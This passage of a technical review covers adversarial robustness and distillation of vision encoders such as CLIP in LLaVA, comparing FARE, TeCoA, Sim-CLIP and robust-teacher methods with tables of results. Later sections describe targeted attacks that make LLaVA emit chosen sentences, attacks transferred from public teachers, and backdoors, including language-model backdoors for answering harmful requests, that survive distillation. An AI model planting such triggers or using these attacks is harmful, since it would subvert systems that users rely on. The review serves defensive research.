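Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder this way on ImageNet, without labels, for two passes. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. Two passes cover about 2.6 million images, or 0.02% of the 12.8 billion that CLIP processed, but searching for the adversarial perturbation multiplies the compute per image by about eleven.

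The loss also helps keep the student's features for clean images close to the teacher's. A zero perturbation is allowed, so the true maximum is at least the squared distance between the student's and teacher's features for the clean image. If the maximum is $\delta^2$, the student's clean features lie within $\delta$ of the teacher's, and no allowed perturbation can move them by more than $2\delta$. The cosine bound from the discussion of frozen teachers then limits the change in zero-shot scores. But ten search steps find only an approximate maximum, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee these bounds.

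Because the features stay close to CLIP's, a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model.

### Training on labels instead

An earlier method, TeCoA, runs the same kind of search but has no teacher. It compares the perturbed image with CLIP's text vectors for ImageNet's 1,000 class names and trains the encoder to give the correct class the highest score.

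Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with this. The loss involves only those 1,000 text vectors, so the image features can move freely relative to any other text. It is also a cosine loss, so it doesn't preserve the feature lengths that LLaVA relies on. FARE's squared distance avoids both problems.

The table compares the encoders when used inside LLaVA and as zero-shot classifiers. The LLaVA score is the average over two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. The zero-shot figure is average accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The number after each method is its training radius.

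| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 attack | LLaVA, 4/255 attack | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 attack | Zero-shot, 4/255 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
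| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's clearest advantage is on clean images, where it beats TeCoA by about 7 to 10 points at the same training radius. Its advantage under attack is smaller, and with the small training radius and the larger attack, TeCoA is 6.5 points better at zero-shot classification. TeCoA also does better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. The version trained at 2/255 correctly classifies 80.2% of clean ImageNet images and 62.3% of attacked ones, compared with 74.2% and 46.1% for FARE.

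Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether an attacker could perturb an image to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, rather than just a wrong one. They used six target sentences and 25 images for each. The attack always worked with the original CLIP and never worked with FARE trained at 4/255. With FARE trained at 2/255, it worked in 2% of cases at the larger attack radius.

### The price on clean images

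FARE lowers LLaVA's clean score by 5.1 points at a training radius of 2/255 and by 11.2 at 4/255. Clean zero-shot accuracy falls by 6.1 and 12.0 points, respectively, so doubling the radius roughly doubles the loss. Whether the larger radius is worth this loss depends on the attacks the model faces. It adds only 3 points for LLaVA against perturbations of 2/255, but 6 points for LLaVA and 12 for zero-shot classification against perturbations of 4/255.

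The drop in score varies a great deal between tasks. On TextVQA, which tests questions about text in photographs, LLaVA's score falls from 37.1 to 31.9 with the small radius and to 27.6 with the large one, a loss of about a quarter. On the general questions of VQAv2, it falls from 74.5 to 71.7 and 68.3. A plausible reason is that a network trained to ignore small changes also has to ignore faint details, and reading depends on fine strokes more than recognising a dog does. LLaVA also makes more mistakes about which objects are in an image. On POPE, which tests this and where 100 is perfect, its score falls from 84.5 to 80.8 and 76.3.

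Nearly half of the zero-shot loss at the small radius comes from one dataset of satellite images, EuroSAT, where accuracy drops from 62.6% to 25.4%. Accuracy rises slightly on Caltech, a dataset of everyday objects. FARE matches CLIP's features only on ImageNet photographs, so the student's features may have drifted from CLIP's on images that look nothing like those photographs. If so, adding some unlabeled satellite images to the training set might recover much of the loss.

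### Sim-CLIP's objection to squared distance

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) replace the squared distance in FARE's loss with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. They argue that distances between points become nearly equal in high-dimensional spaces, so squared distance can't separate similar images from unrelated ones. They also argue that squared distance favours pixel-level similarity over meaning.

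Neither objection is convincing. For vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1,

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b),$$

so if squared distances between such vectors were all nearly equal, the cosines would be too. Hossain and Imteaj note this equivalence themselves. As for pixels, FARE measures the distance between feature vectors and never compares pixels. The real difference is that cosine similarity ignores length, which is what Schlarmann and colleagues consider a fault in TeCoA.

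Sim-CLIP also does without the frozen teacher. One network processes both the clean and the perturbed image, giving features $c$ and $p$, and the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(p, \mathrm{sg}(c)) + \cos(\mathrm{sg}(p), c)\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the vector as a constant. Hossain and Imteaj add it to prevent collapse, but as published it can't. By the product rule, the gradients of the two terms add up to half the gradient of $-\cos(p,c)$ without stop-gradient, and a constant output minimises that loss. SimSiam, which also uses stop-gradient, has a predictor that breaks this symmetry. Sim-CLIP probably avoids collapse because it starts from CLIP's weights and trains for only two passes at a low learning rate.

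In Hossain and Imteaj's own tests, Sim-CLIP mostly did better than FARE. With a training radius of 4/255 and attacks of the same size, LLaVA's captions for COCO photographs scored 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE. But Schlarmann and colleagues measured 40.9 for FARE on the same kind of test, so Hossain and Imteaj's attack was probably much weaker. A weak attack makes any defence look better and can change which of two defences scores higher.

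### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

A later comparison doesn't support Sim-CLIP's advantage. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP for a higher image resolution and tested them in LLaVA alongside several other encoders. The table gives average scores on two captioning tests and four question-answering tests. The attack combines several searches at a radius of 8/255, twice the training radius.

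| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as FARE's encoder, but its developers trained it on perturbed images and their captions from a web-scale collection. It beats FARE by a wide margin on both clean and attacked images. Malik and colleagues conclude that keeping a robust encoder's features close to CLIP's limits how robust it can be, and that developers should instead train LLaVA around an encoder like AdvXLCLIP-L.

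These results are a good reason to prefer AdvXLCLIP-L if retraining LLaVA is practical. They don't establish that staying close to CLIP limits how well FARE can do, because AdvXLCLIP-L also had vastly more adversarial training than FARE's two passes through ImageNet. The ViT-B/16 in the table was also trained without the constraint to stay close to CLIP, and it did worse than FARE, though it is a smaller network. Training FARE on a web-scale dataset would help separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the amount of training.

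Training the rest of LLaVA can't make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues kept CLIP's encoder frozen and trained the other parts on attacked images, the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the strongest attack were about zero. With the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%, with a small loss on clean images. Training the robust encoder along with the rest, instead of leaving it frozen, lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

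### When a robust teacher makes a poor student

FARE's teacher is the original CLIP, which fails completely under attack. Many methods for compressing robust classifiers instead use a teacher that already resists attacks, but their results are surprisingly erratic.

In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) distilled several robust teachers into the same small network, a ResNet-18, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under a standard set of attacks at 8/255. The teachers' names include their depth and width.

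| Teacher | Teacher, attacked | Student, attacked | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |
| WRN-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. The most robust teacher's student reached 44.1%. Without a teacher, a ResNet-18 reached 40.9% with standard adversarial training and 46.5% with TRADES, a refinement of that training. The second and third teachers are about equally robust, but the smaller one's student did 10 points worse. This is evidence against the common explanation that a small student can't learn effectively from a very large teacher.

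Lee and Chung's explanation is in the last column. They take the perturbation that confuses the student most and show it to the teacher. The image counts as transferable if the teacher's response is then at least as close to its response under an attack on itself as to its clean response. In symbols, with $t$ for the teacher and $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$ for the perturbations computed against the student and the teacher, the condition is

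$$\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x+\delta_S)\,\Vert\,t(x)\big) \ge \mathrm{KL}\big(t(x+\delta_S)\,\Vert\,t(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

If few images are transferable, the teacher assigns almost all its probability to the right class even on images that thoroughly confuse the student. Its outputs are then nearly the same as bare labels, and the student overfits. With the WRN-94-16 teacher, the student's accuracy on attacked test images fell 5.4 points from its peak during training, compared with 0.15 points when the student learned from the WRN-34-10 teacher.

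One experiment supports the idea that the teacher's confidence causes the overfitting. Lee and Chung took the WRN-70-16 teacher, which had worked well, and gradually mixed the correct labels into its outputs. The more they mixed in, the less stable the student became and the more it overfitted, although the teacher hadn't changed.

Their remedy weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's prediction, so that images with confident predictions hardly count. With the WRN-94-16 teacher, the student reached 50.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method. With a good teacher, weighting made almost no difference (52.7% with it, 52.6% without). Choosing a suitable teacher therefore still worked better than weighting the images when using an unsuitable one.

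### Features the student can't learn

A follow-up, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), looks for the cause of low transferability in particular training images. Lee and Chung trained 60 robust models of each of four architectures, using six methods with ten random starting points each. They found images in CIFAR-10's 50,000-image training set that all 60 models of an architecture failed on, even though the models had trained on them. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. Most of the images can't be mislabelled or meaningless, since larger networks learn them. Classifying them seems to depend on features that a small network can't compute reliably under attack.

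A short calculation shows why this matters in distillation. Take a problem with two classes, and let $s$ and $t$ be the student's and teacher's scores in favour of the correct one. If $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to $s$ is

$$\sigma(s) - \sigma(t).$$

Suppose the student can't compute the feature that identifies the heron in one photograph, so $s$ is about 0 and the student's probability is 0.5. If the teacher gives a probability of 1, the gradient stays near $-0.5$ at every step. The student can shrink it only by memorising something irrelevant about that photograph, such as a pattern of background noise. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the gradient is zero and the photograph doesn't change the student's weights.

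Lee and Chung prove that this can make the student fail under attack in a simplified model, a two-layer network that has no access to one of two useful features. With a teacher that is uncertain about images that depend on the hidden feature, the student's error under attack approaches zero on new images of the kind it can learn. With a teacher that uses the hidden feature confidently, the error on those same images stays near one half or higher, because the student memorises noise that an attacker can exploit. Both students learn the feature that is available to them. The second teacher is a good classifier, but it is unsuitable for a student that cannot use the hidden feature.

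In the model, the student can never learn the hidden feature, whereas a real network may learn it partly or late. The pattern still appears in real experiments. Lee and Chung compared two teachers whose average entropies on the difficult images were 0.059 and 1.882, out of a maximum of 2.303 for ten classes. Across five distillation methods, the confident teacher's students averaged 40.7% accuracy under attack and the uncertain teacher's 50.6%, with about the same accuracy on clean images. The two teachers differ in more than their entropy, but across a larger set of teachers, higher entropy on difficult images also correlated with better students, while greater teacher robustness correlated with worse ones.

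Čuk and colleagues found a similar problem with thumbnails, where the teacher made confident predictions from detail that was missing from the student's images. Here the information is in the image, but the student can't use it. FARE is probably less affected, because its student is as large as the teacher and starts with the same weights, and two passes through 1.3 million images leave little opportunity to memorise noise.

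### Clean or attacked teacher features

FARE's teacher always receives the clean image. This is necessary when the teacher is CLIP, because CLIP's zero-shot accuracy under attack is zero and a student trained to match its features on attacked images would learn the same errors. A robust teacher still produces sensible outputs under attack, so the trainer could give it either version. In discrete adversarial distillation, for example, the teacher receives the altered image as well.

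*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares the two options for models that come with a proof of robustness. A model can withstand every known attack and still fail against a new one, whereas a certificate proves that no perturbation within the radius changes the model's answer for a given image. Such proofs rarely finish in a reasonable time for models with ordinary adversarial training, while models trained for certification are less accurate.

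De Palma's ideal distillation loss has the same form as FARE's. It is the largest squared distance between the student's features, for any allowed perturbation, and the teacher's clean features. A search can only underestimate this maximum. To get a figure that is certainly high enough, De Palma computes a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each student feature over all allowed perturbations. With $t_i$ for the teacher's feature, the loss can't exceed

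$$\sum_i \max\{(l_i - t_i)^2,\,(u_i - t_i)^2\}.$$

If the teacher's feature is 0.6 and the student's must lie between 0.4 and 0.9, that feature contributes at most 0.09. Training combines these limits with the result of the search. It also adds a separate loss on the labels, which makes the student certifiable.

The teacher has the same architecture as the student and was trained with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, distilling from it raised the student's certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and its clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%, averaged over six runs. De Palma could certify the teacher on 1.2% of the images tested, so the student's certificates came from the other loss.

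De Palma then varied the teacher. These results are for the same dataset and radius, with one run each.

| Teacher | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| Robust, sees the clean image | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Robust, sees the attacked image | 81.39% | 64.15% |
| Ordinary, sees the clean image | 81.48% | 62.52% |

Clean features were 0.45 points better than attacked ones, but certified accuracy varies enough between runs that the difference could be chance. At 8/255, clean features were 0.5 points better on certified accuracy and 0.5 points worse on clean images. The choice probably matters little here because a robust teacher's features change much less under attack than CLIP's.

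Whether the teacher was robust mattered more. A teacher without adversarial training improved clean accuracy as much as the robust one did, but left certified accuracy a point lower than with no teacher. De Palma concludes that the teacher's robustness is essential. FARE seems to contradict this, because it trains a robust student from a teacher that isn't robust.

The results conflict mostly because the students started with different levels of robustness. FARE's student started from CLIP, which has none, so its robustness could only increase. De Palma's student already had certificates for 63.5% of images from its training on labels, and learning from the ordinary teacher moved it away from the features that made them possible. In both cases, the ordinary teacher provided good features for clean images, and robustness had to come from the rest of the training.

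An ordinary teacher's clean features are still harder to match under attack. They depend partly on faint patterns that a small perturbation can erase, so a student that tries to match them for every perturbation has to give up some accuracy or some stability. A robust teacher relies on those patterns much less. FARE's loss of 5 to 12 points on clean images may come partly from copying a fragile teacher, but Schlarmann and colleagues had a good reason to accept it, since CLIP's text vectors and LLaVA are both matched to CLIP's features. A robust teacher with different features would have required retraining LLaVA.

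### Do these students also handle ordinary corruptions?

A student that withstands the most damaging small change to an image should also withstand random noise of the same size, and probably much stronger noise, since random changes mostly cancel. Malik and colleagues' measurements fit this. They added random noise to attacked images and compared the features with those of the clean originals. For a version of LLaVA built on AdvXLCLIP-L and trained further on attacked images, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.95 as the noise increased.

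But even with the original CLIP, adding this noise to clean images barely affected LLaVA's answers, and adding it to attacked images improved them by disrupting the perturbation. The similarity between CLIP's features for attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71, and LLaVA's scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models. Malik and colleagues caution that this defence fails against an attacker who knows exactly how it works and adapts fully to it.

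Fog and blur can change many pixels by far more than four steps, and in a coordinated way, so training on tiny perturbations gives little reason to expect protection against them. Lee and Chung (2025) tested students on versions of CIFAR-10 with corruptions such as noise and blur but no attack. The students shared a WRN-28-10 teacher and differed in the distillation method.

| Distillation method | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on shifted images |
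|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 40.6% | 75.0% |
| IGDM | 44.8% | 71.2% |
| Entropy weighting | 50.4% | 74.5% |

A ten-point gain in robustness to attacks brought no improvement on the shifted images. Zhou and colleagues found that some kinds of adversarial training do help with corruptions, but the perturbations in the method that did best in their comparison visibly changed texture and shape. A developer who expects fog should therefore still train on fog. FARE's loss allows this, since the same clean teacher features can be the target for both a foggy copy of the image and an attacked one.

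## Errors and vulnerabilities the student inherits

A student trained to match a frozen teacher's features or probabilities can inherit the teacher's faults along with its abilities. These faults include mistakes on clean images, biases, hidden backdoors and weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary distillation, where both networks receive the same clean input. Students that see degraded inputs probably share these problems because they learn from the same kinds of teacher, but researchers have rarely checked.

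### Habits the training images never show

A student can pick up a teacher's behaviour on inputs that distillation didn't cover. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) explain this with a linear classifier in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* A linear classifier with $m$ input features has $m$ weights and a bias. A student that matches the teacher's scores on $m+1$ points in general position must have the same weights and bias, so the two agree on every input. Labels constrain the student much less, because many boundaries can separate the same points.

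The effect is only partial in deep networks. Ojha and colleagues trained an ImageNet teacher to ignore changes of colour, then distilled it into a student using images without such changes. The teacher gave an image and its recoloured copy the same class 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher and 82.1% for the distilled student. Distillation therefore closed about half the gap between the first student and the teacher. Harmful habits can transfer in the same way as this useful one.

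### Mistakes on clean images

If a teacher takes a clear photograph of a stork for a heron, "heron" becomes the target for every damaged copy of that photograph. A label loss pulls the other way, and the result depends on how the two losses are weighted. Suppose the teacher's loss has weight $\alpha$ and the label loss $1-\alpha$, both at temperature 1. If the teacher gives class $i$ the probability $q_i$ and the correct class is $y$, a student that can fit each image separately does best by outputting

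$$p_i = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[i=y] + \alpha\, q_i.$$

The correct class therefore beats the teacher's wrong favourite $k$ only if

$$q_k - q_y < \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

When the label and the teacher's prediction have equal weight, the combined target practically always favors the labeled class. With 70% of the weight on the teacher, it does so only if the teacher's probability for the wrong class is less than 43 percentage points above its probability for the labeled class. With 90%, the gap must be under 11 points.

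*Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026) uses a teacher that classifies school pupils' explanations by the misconception behind them. For one explanation, the teacher assigned a probability of 53% to the wrong category and 43% to the right one. For another, it assigned 94% to the wrong category and 4% to the right one. At a teacher weight of 70%, labels would correct the first error but not the second, more confident one.

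Developers can also change the teacher's signal where it is wrong. *JetCoRD* (2026), which classifies sprays of particles from collisions, sets the teacher's loss to zero on examples the teacher gets wrong. This also discards any useful information in the teacher's output about the other classes. *Parameter-Free Logit Distillation via Sorting Mechanism* (2025) instead uses the correct label to rearrange the teacher's output. *Learning Beyond Full Imitation* (2026) changes the teacher's gradient as little as possible while preserving every gain the label loss would have made in the correct class's lead over the others.

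*ErrOPD* (2026) trained teacher language models to cut lists short after the seventh item, to see how far the mistake would spread. A teacher that did this in 48% of samples produced a student that did it in about 25%. A teacher that did it in 78% produced a student that did it in about 63%, though most of that student's outputs were malformed. These students used the usual KL divergence, which penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher favours. Reversing the divergence weights each output by the student's own probability, so a mistake the student almost never makes has little effect on the loss. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), students of a teacher trained to write "tha" for "the" copied the error more as the weight on the teacher's loss rose, as the formula above suggests.

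Most students of foundation models train without ground-truth labels, but they can still correct a teacher's isolated mistakes by averaging over similar examples. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) analyses this in a simplified model where a fraction $\rho$ of the teacher's labels are wrong. When $\rho$ is small, averaging can correct the wrong labels because most similar examples are labelled correctly. When $\rho$ is close to one half, the student's accuracy is exactly $1-\rho$, so it corrects nothing. A foundation model's mistakes are probably less scattered than in this analysis. If the model labels most storks as herons, similar examples are mislabelled too, and degradation that makes the birds look more alike won't help.

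A student that copies features makes no class predictions until someone adds a classifier. A classifier trained on correct labels can separate herons from storks if the teacher's features for them differ, even if the teacher's zero-shot predictions confused the two. Labels added after distillation can't separate the birds if their features are the same.

### Written words and backgrounds

If someone sticks a handwritten label on an object, CLIP may classify it as whatever the label names, which is a well-known weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which such text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. It also describes work tracing the problem to a few attention heads in CLIP's later layers, which pass information about the words to the class token. CLIP computes its image vector from that token, and students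 of CLIP usually learn to match this vector.

If a teacher's outputs depend too heavily on writing in an image, a student that matches it closely on photographs containing text should inherit this weakness. Researchers don't seem to have measured this in distilled students, with or without degraded inputs. Heavy blur might reduce the problem by making small words illegible, but large lettering would remain readable. *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses the components responsible for the weakness in CLIP without retraining the model. A developer could try this on the teacher before distillation so that the targets depend less on the writing.

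In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) found direct evidence for other biases. They distilled image and text classifiers that had various protections against misleading cues. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, tests whether a classifier relies on the background to tell waterbirds from land birds. They measured the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary test examples and its accuracy on examples where the misleading cues fail. Students often had larger gaps than their teachers, and a larger teacher didn't reliably help. For the smallest students trained without special protection, using a larger teacher widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

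Distillation improved accuracy on ordinary examples compared with training the same student without a teacher, but it hardly changed accuracy on difficult ones. Testing only ordinary examples would not have shown this. Cheng and colleagues recommend better training data, repeated distillation, and starting the student from the teacher's weights. Many students that see degraded inputs already start from those weights. They are also the same size as their teachers, which should help because bias protections transferred best between networks of similar size.

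Balanced training data doesn't fully protect a student from its teacher's bias. Ojha and colleagues trained a classifier to identify gender from faces, using data chosen to make it about equally accurate across races. They then used it as the student of a teacher that was more accurate overall but worse on one race. The student's overall accuracy rose, but it gained less on that race, even though its training images hadn't changed.

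A student can also acquire a bias its teacher doesn't have, as Popp and colleagues' student did with hair colour. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) distilled image classifiers on data with artificial misleading cues. Students trained with simple methods had nearly random accuracy on test images, while those trained with a method that matched the teacher's internal strategy more closely stayed accurate. A similar problem could arise with degraded inputs if, say, most of the foggy training images showed boats.

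### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a poisoned classifier might work normally but report "heron" whenever an image contains a small printed pattern. One might expect distillation on clean images to remove the backdoor, because the student never trains on the teacher's response to the trigger.

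Conventional backdoors often don't survive distillation. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled ImageNet classifiers containing four well-known types. The triggers worked on 97.7% to 99.98% of images in a ResNet-50 teacher, but on less than 1% in its ResNet-18 student. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found similar results for language models, using six existing backdoors designed to make a model answer harmful requests. None worked more than 5.7% of the time in the student, including one that worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher.

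But this protection fails when the trigger resembles something in the distillation data. Lee and colleagues also tested triggers based on patterns already common in ordinary images, which worked in 96.2% and 96.7% of cases after distillation. The teacher had learned to associate the pattern with the attacker's chosen class, and the student picked up the association from clean images containing the pattern. When the researchers removed the target class from a smaller distillation set, the success rate fell to zero. De Muri and colleagues found that triggers built from common words reached success rates of about 60% in students. An earlier image study, *INK* (2023), reported that a backdoor based on natural image features was at least as effective in the student as in the teacher.

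A backdoor can survive distillation even when its trigger is unusual. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, planted the same kind of trigger in several ways. The backdoor worked on nearly every image in each teacher, but its success rate in students ranged from under 4% to over 97%. They think some ways of planting it also slightly change the teacher's responses to ordinary images, which gives the student enough signal to learn the backdoor. Success also rose from 18.5% when the teacher's loss had a weight of 0.1 to 99.5% at 0.9. Labels offer limited protection. When the label and teacher losses had equal weights, the labels should have corrected nearly any mistake on a training image, but the backdoor still worked 97.4% of the time because no training image contained the trigger.

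The student's starting weights also affect what it inherits. In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether distillation could clean a poisoned image encoder. They first fine-tuned the encoder on a small set of clean images to make a safer teacher, then distilled it into students with different starting weights. The table gives averages over three classification tasks for one type of backdoor.

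| Encoder | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned original | 75.9% | 99.2% |
| Teacher, after fine-tuning on clean images | 68.0% | 21.6% |
| Student started from the poisoned weights | 69.5% | 27.5% |
| Student started from random weights | 70.2% | 17.5% |
| Student first trained on a few clean images | 68.8% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning the teacher. The student that started from the poisoned weights ended up with a stronger backdoor than its teacher, presumably because training on clean images did little to change the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. Distillation was also less effective against a newer backdoor, lowering its success rate only from 52.5% to 41.0%.

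Backdoors are a particular concern for students that see degraded inputs, since many of them start as copies of an encoder downloaded from the internet. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) planted backdoors in models that control robots, and the backdoors still worked in 79.8% to 95.3% of cases on average after users fine-tuned the models on clean data. That study didn't involve distillation, but a student copied from a poisoned encoder also starts with poisoned weights and then trains further.

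Nobody seems to have tested whether blurring or masking the student's images during distillation helps remove a backdoor. Degrading images at test time isn't a reliable defence. Heavy blur and strong JPEG compression left Lee and colleagues' triggers working on at least 99% of images in a ResNet-50. Severe masking might work better against a small trigger, but that is a guess.

The safest course is to get the teacher from a trusted source. If that isn't possible, a developer can start the student from clean or random weights, which makes it less capable at the start, or try to clean the teacher first. The method in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) also starts with an untrained student and tries to copy only the teacher's harmless knowledge. Wang and Zhao cleaned one of their teachers with an existing method, which lowered the backdoor's success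 rate in the student from 97.5% to 3.3%. But the student's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 85.7%, and the teacher's fell by 17 points. Cleaning can also fail. In a ResNet-50, one of Lee and colleagues' backdoors still worked 99.8% of the time after fine-tuning.

A student can learn a backdoor from manipulated distillation images even if its teacher has none. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) added manipulated images to the distillation set that an unmodified teacher already assigned to the attacker's chosen class. The student trained on these images learned the backdoor.

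### Attacks computed on the public teacher

Anyone can download CLIP, DINO or SAM and compute adversarial perturbations against it. If these perturbations also work on models derived from the original, keeping a student's weights private doesn't protect the student from them. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) makes this argument for models that read electrical activity in the brain, and points out that one weakness in a public encoder could affect many separate systems built on it. The attacks in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) disrupt an encoder's features directly, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether the final system classifies images or estimates depth.

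Ojha and colleagues measured how much distillation adds to the risk that images altered to fool a teacher will also fool its student. Images altered to fool a ResNet-50 teacher fooled a ResNet-18 student trained without that teacher 44.2% of the time, and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. Most of the risk therefore came from similarities the networks had without distillation. Images altered to fool an unrelated network were about equally effective against distilled and undistilled students, so the increase was specific to the teacher. The increase didn't appear when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a convolutional network.

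These students didn't start from the teacher's weights. Students that do may be more vulnerable to attacks computed on the teacher, judging by tests on models derived from SAM. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) computed attacks on the ViT-B version of SAM that also greatly reduced the accuracy of the matching version of HQ-SAM, which adds new parts to SAM's own weights. The attacks reduced accuracy less for MobileSAM, which has a much smaller encoder distilled from SAM. But MobileSAM's teacher was a larger version of SAM than the one attacked, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of shared weights, architecture and distillation.

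Extensive retraining can also make attacks transfer less well between models. In *VEAttack* (2025), attacks computed on the heavily adapted encoders of two multimodal models were largely ineffective against other models. A student retrained to handle 90% masking may similarly differ enough from CLIP to resist some attacks computed on CLIP, but training it to stay close to CLIP on clean images limits how much it can differ.

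Blurring or compressing an image after an attacker has perturbed it can weaken the attack. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a single perturbation designed to work on any image succeeded 82.9% of the time. A mild blur reduced this to 25.9%, and moderate JPEG compression to 9.3%. However, an attacker who can alter the image after the camera has blurred it avoids this problem, and one who expects the damage can account for it. Adversarial training against the frozen teacher's clean features, as in FARE, is a more dependable defense. Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE against attackers with full access to the student, who should generally be more dangerous than attackers with access only to its teacher.

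### Teachers outside their domain

A teacher trained on everyday photographs may give poor targets for X-rays or microscope slides. *DINO-MX* (2025) describes large differences between natural and medical images, but notes that models pretrained on natural images can match the best results on medical images after suitable fine-tuning. The developer would have to fine-tune the teacher before freezing it.

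A specialist teacher isn't always better, though. *Single-Channel Tissue Segmentation via Cross-Modal Distillation from Foundation Models* (2026) compared the general-purpose SAM with CellSAM, a version for cells. Distilling from either gave better results than training without a teacher, but SAM produced the better student in every combination of student model and dataset. The teacher's accuracy on the tissue images predicted the result better than its specialisation did. That accuracy is easy to measure before distillation if some labelled clean images are available.

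Specialist teachers can still help with particular faults. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses teachers trained on carefully chosen data to stop students from relying on misleading cues in medical images. In a test of detecting collapsed lungs, a teacher trained on X-rays from a different institution also helped, but it needed more training data than one trained on about 140 images from the student's own dataset.

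*Med-RADIO* (2026) trains a student with two kinds of frozen teacher, a general medical model and specialists in different types of medical image. Small added networks translate the student's features into each teacher's format, so the teachers don't have to share the same coordinates. However, the student trains only by distillation, so it has no labels to correct a mistake that its teachers share.
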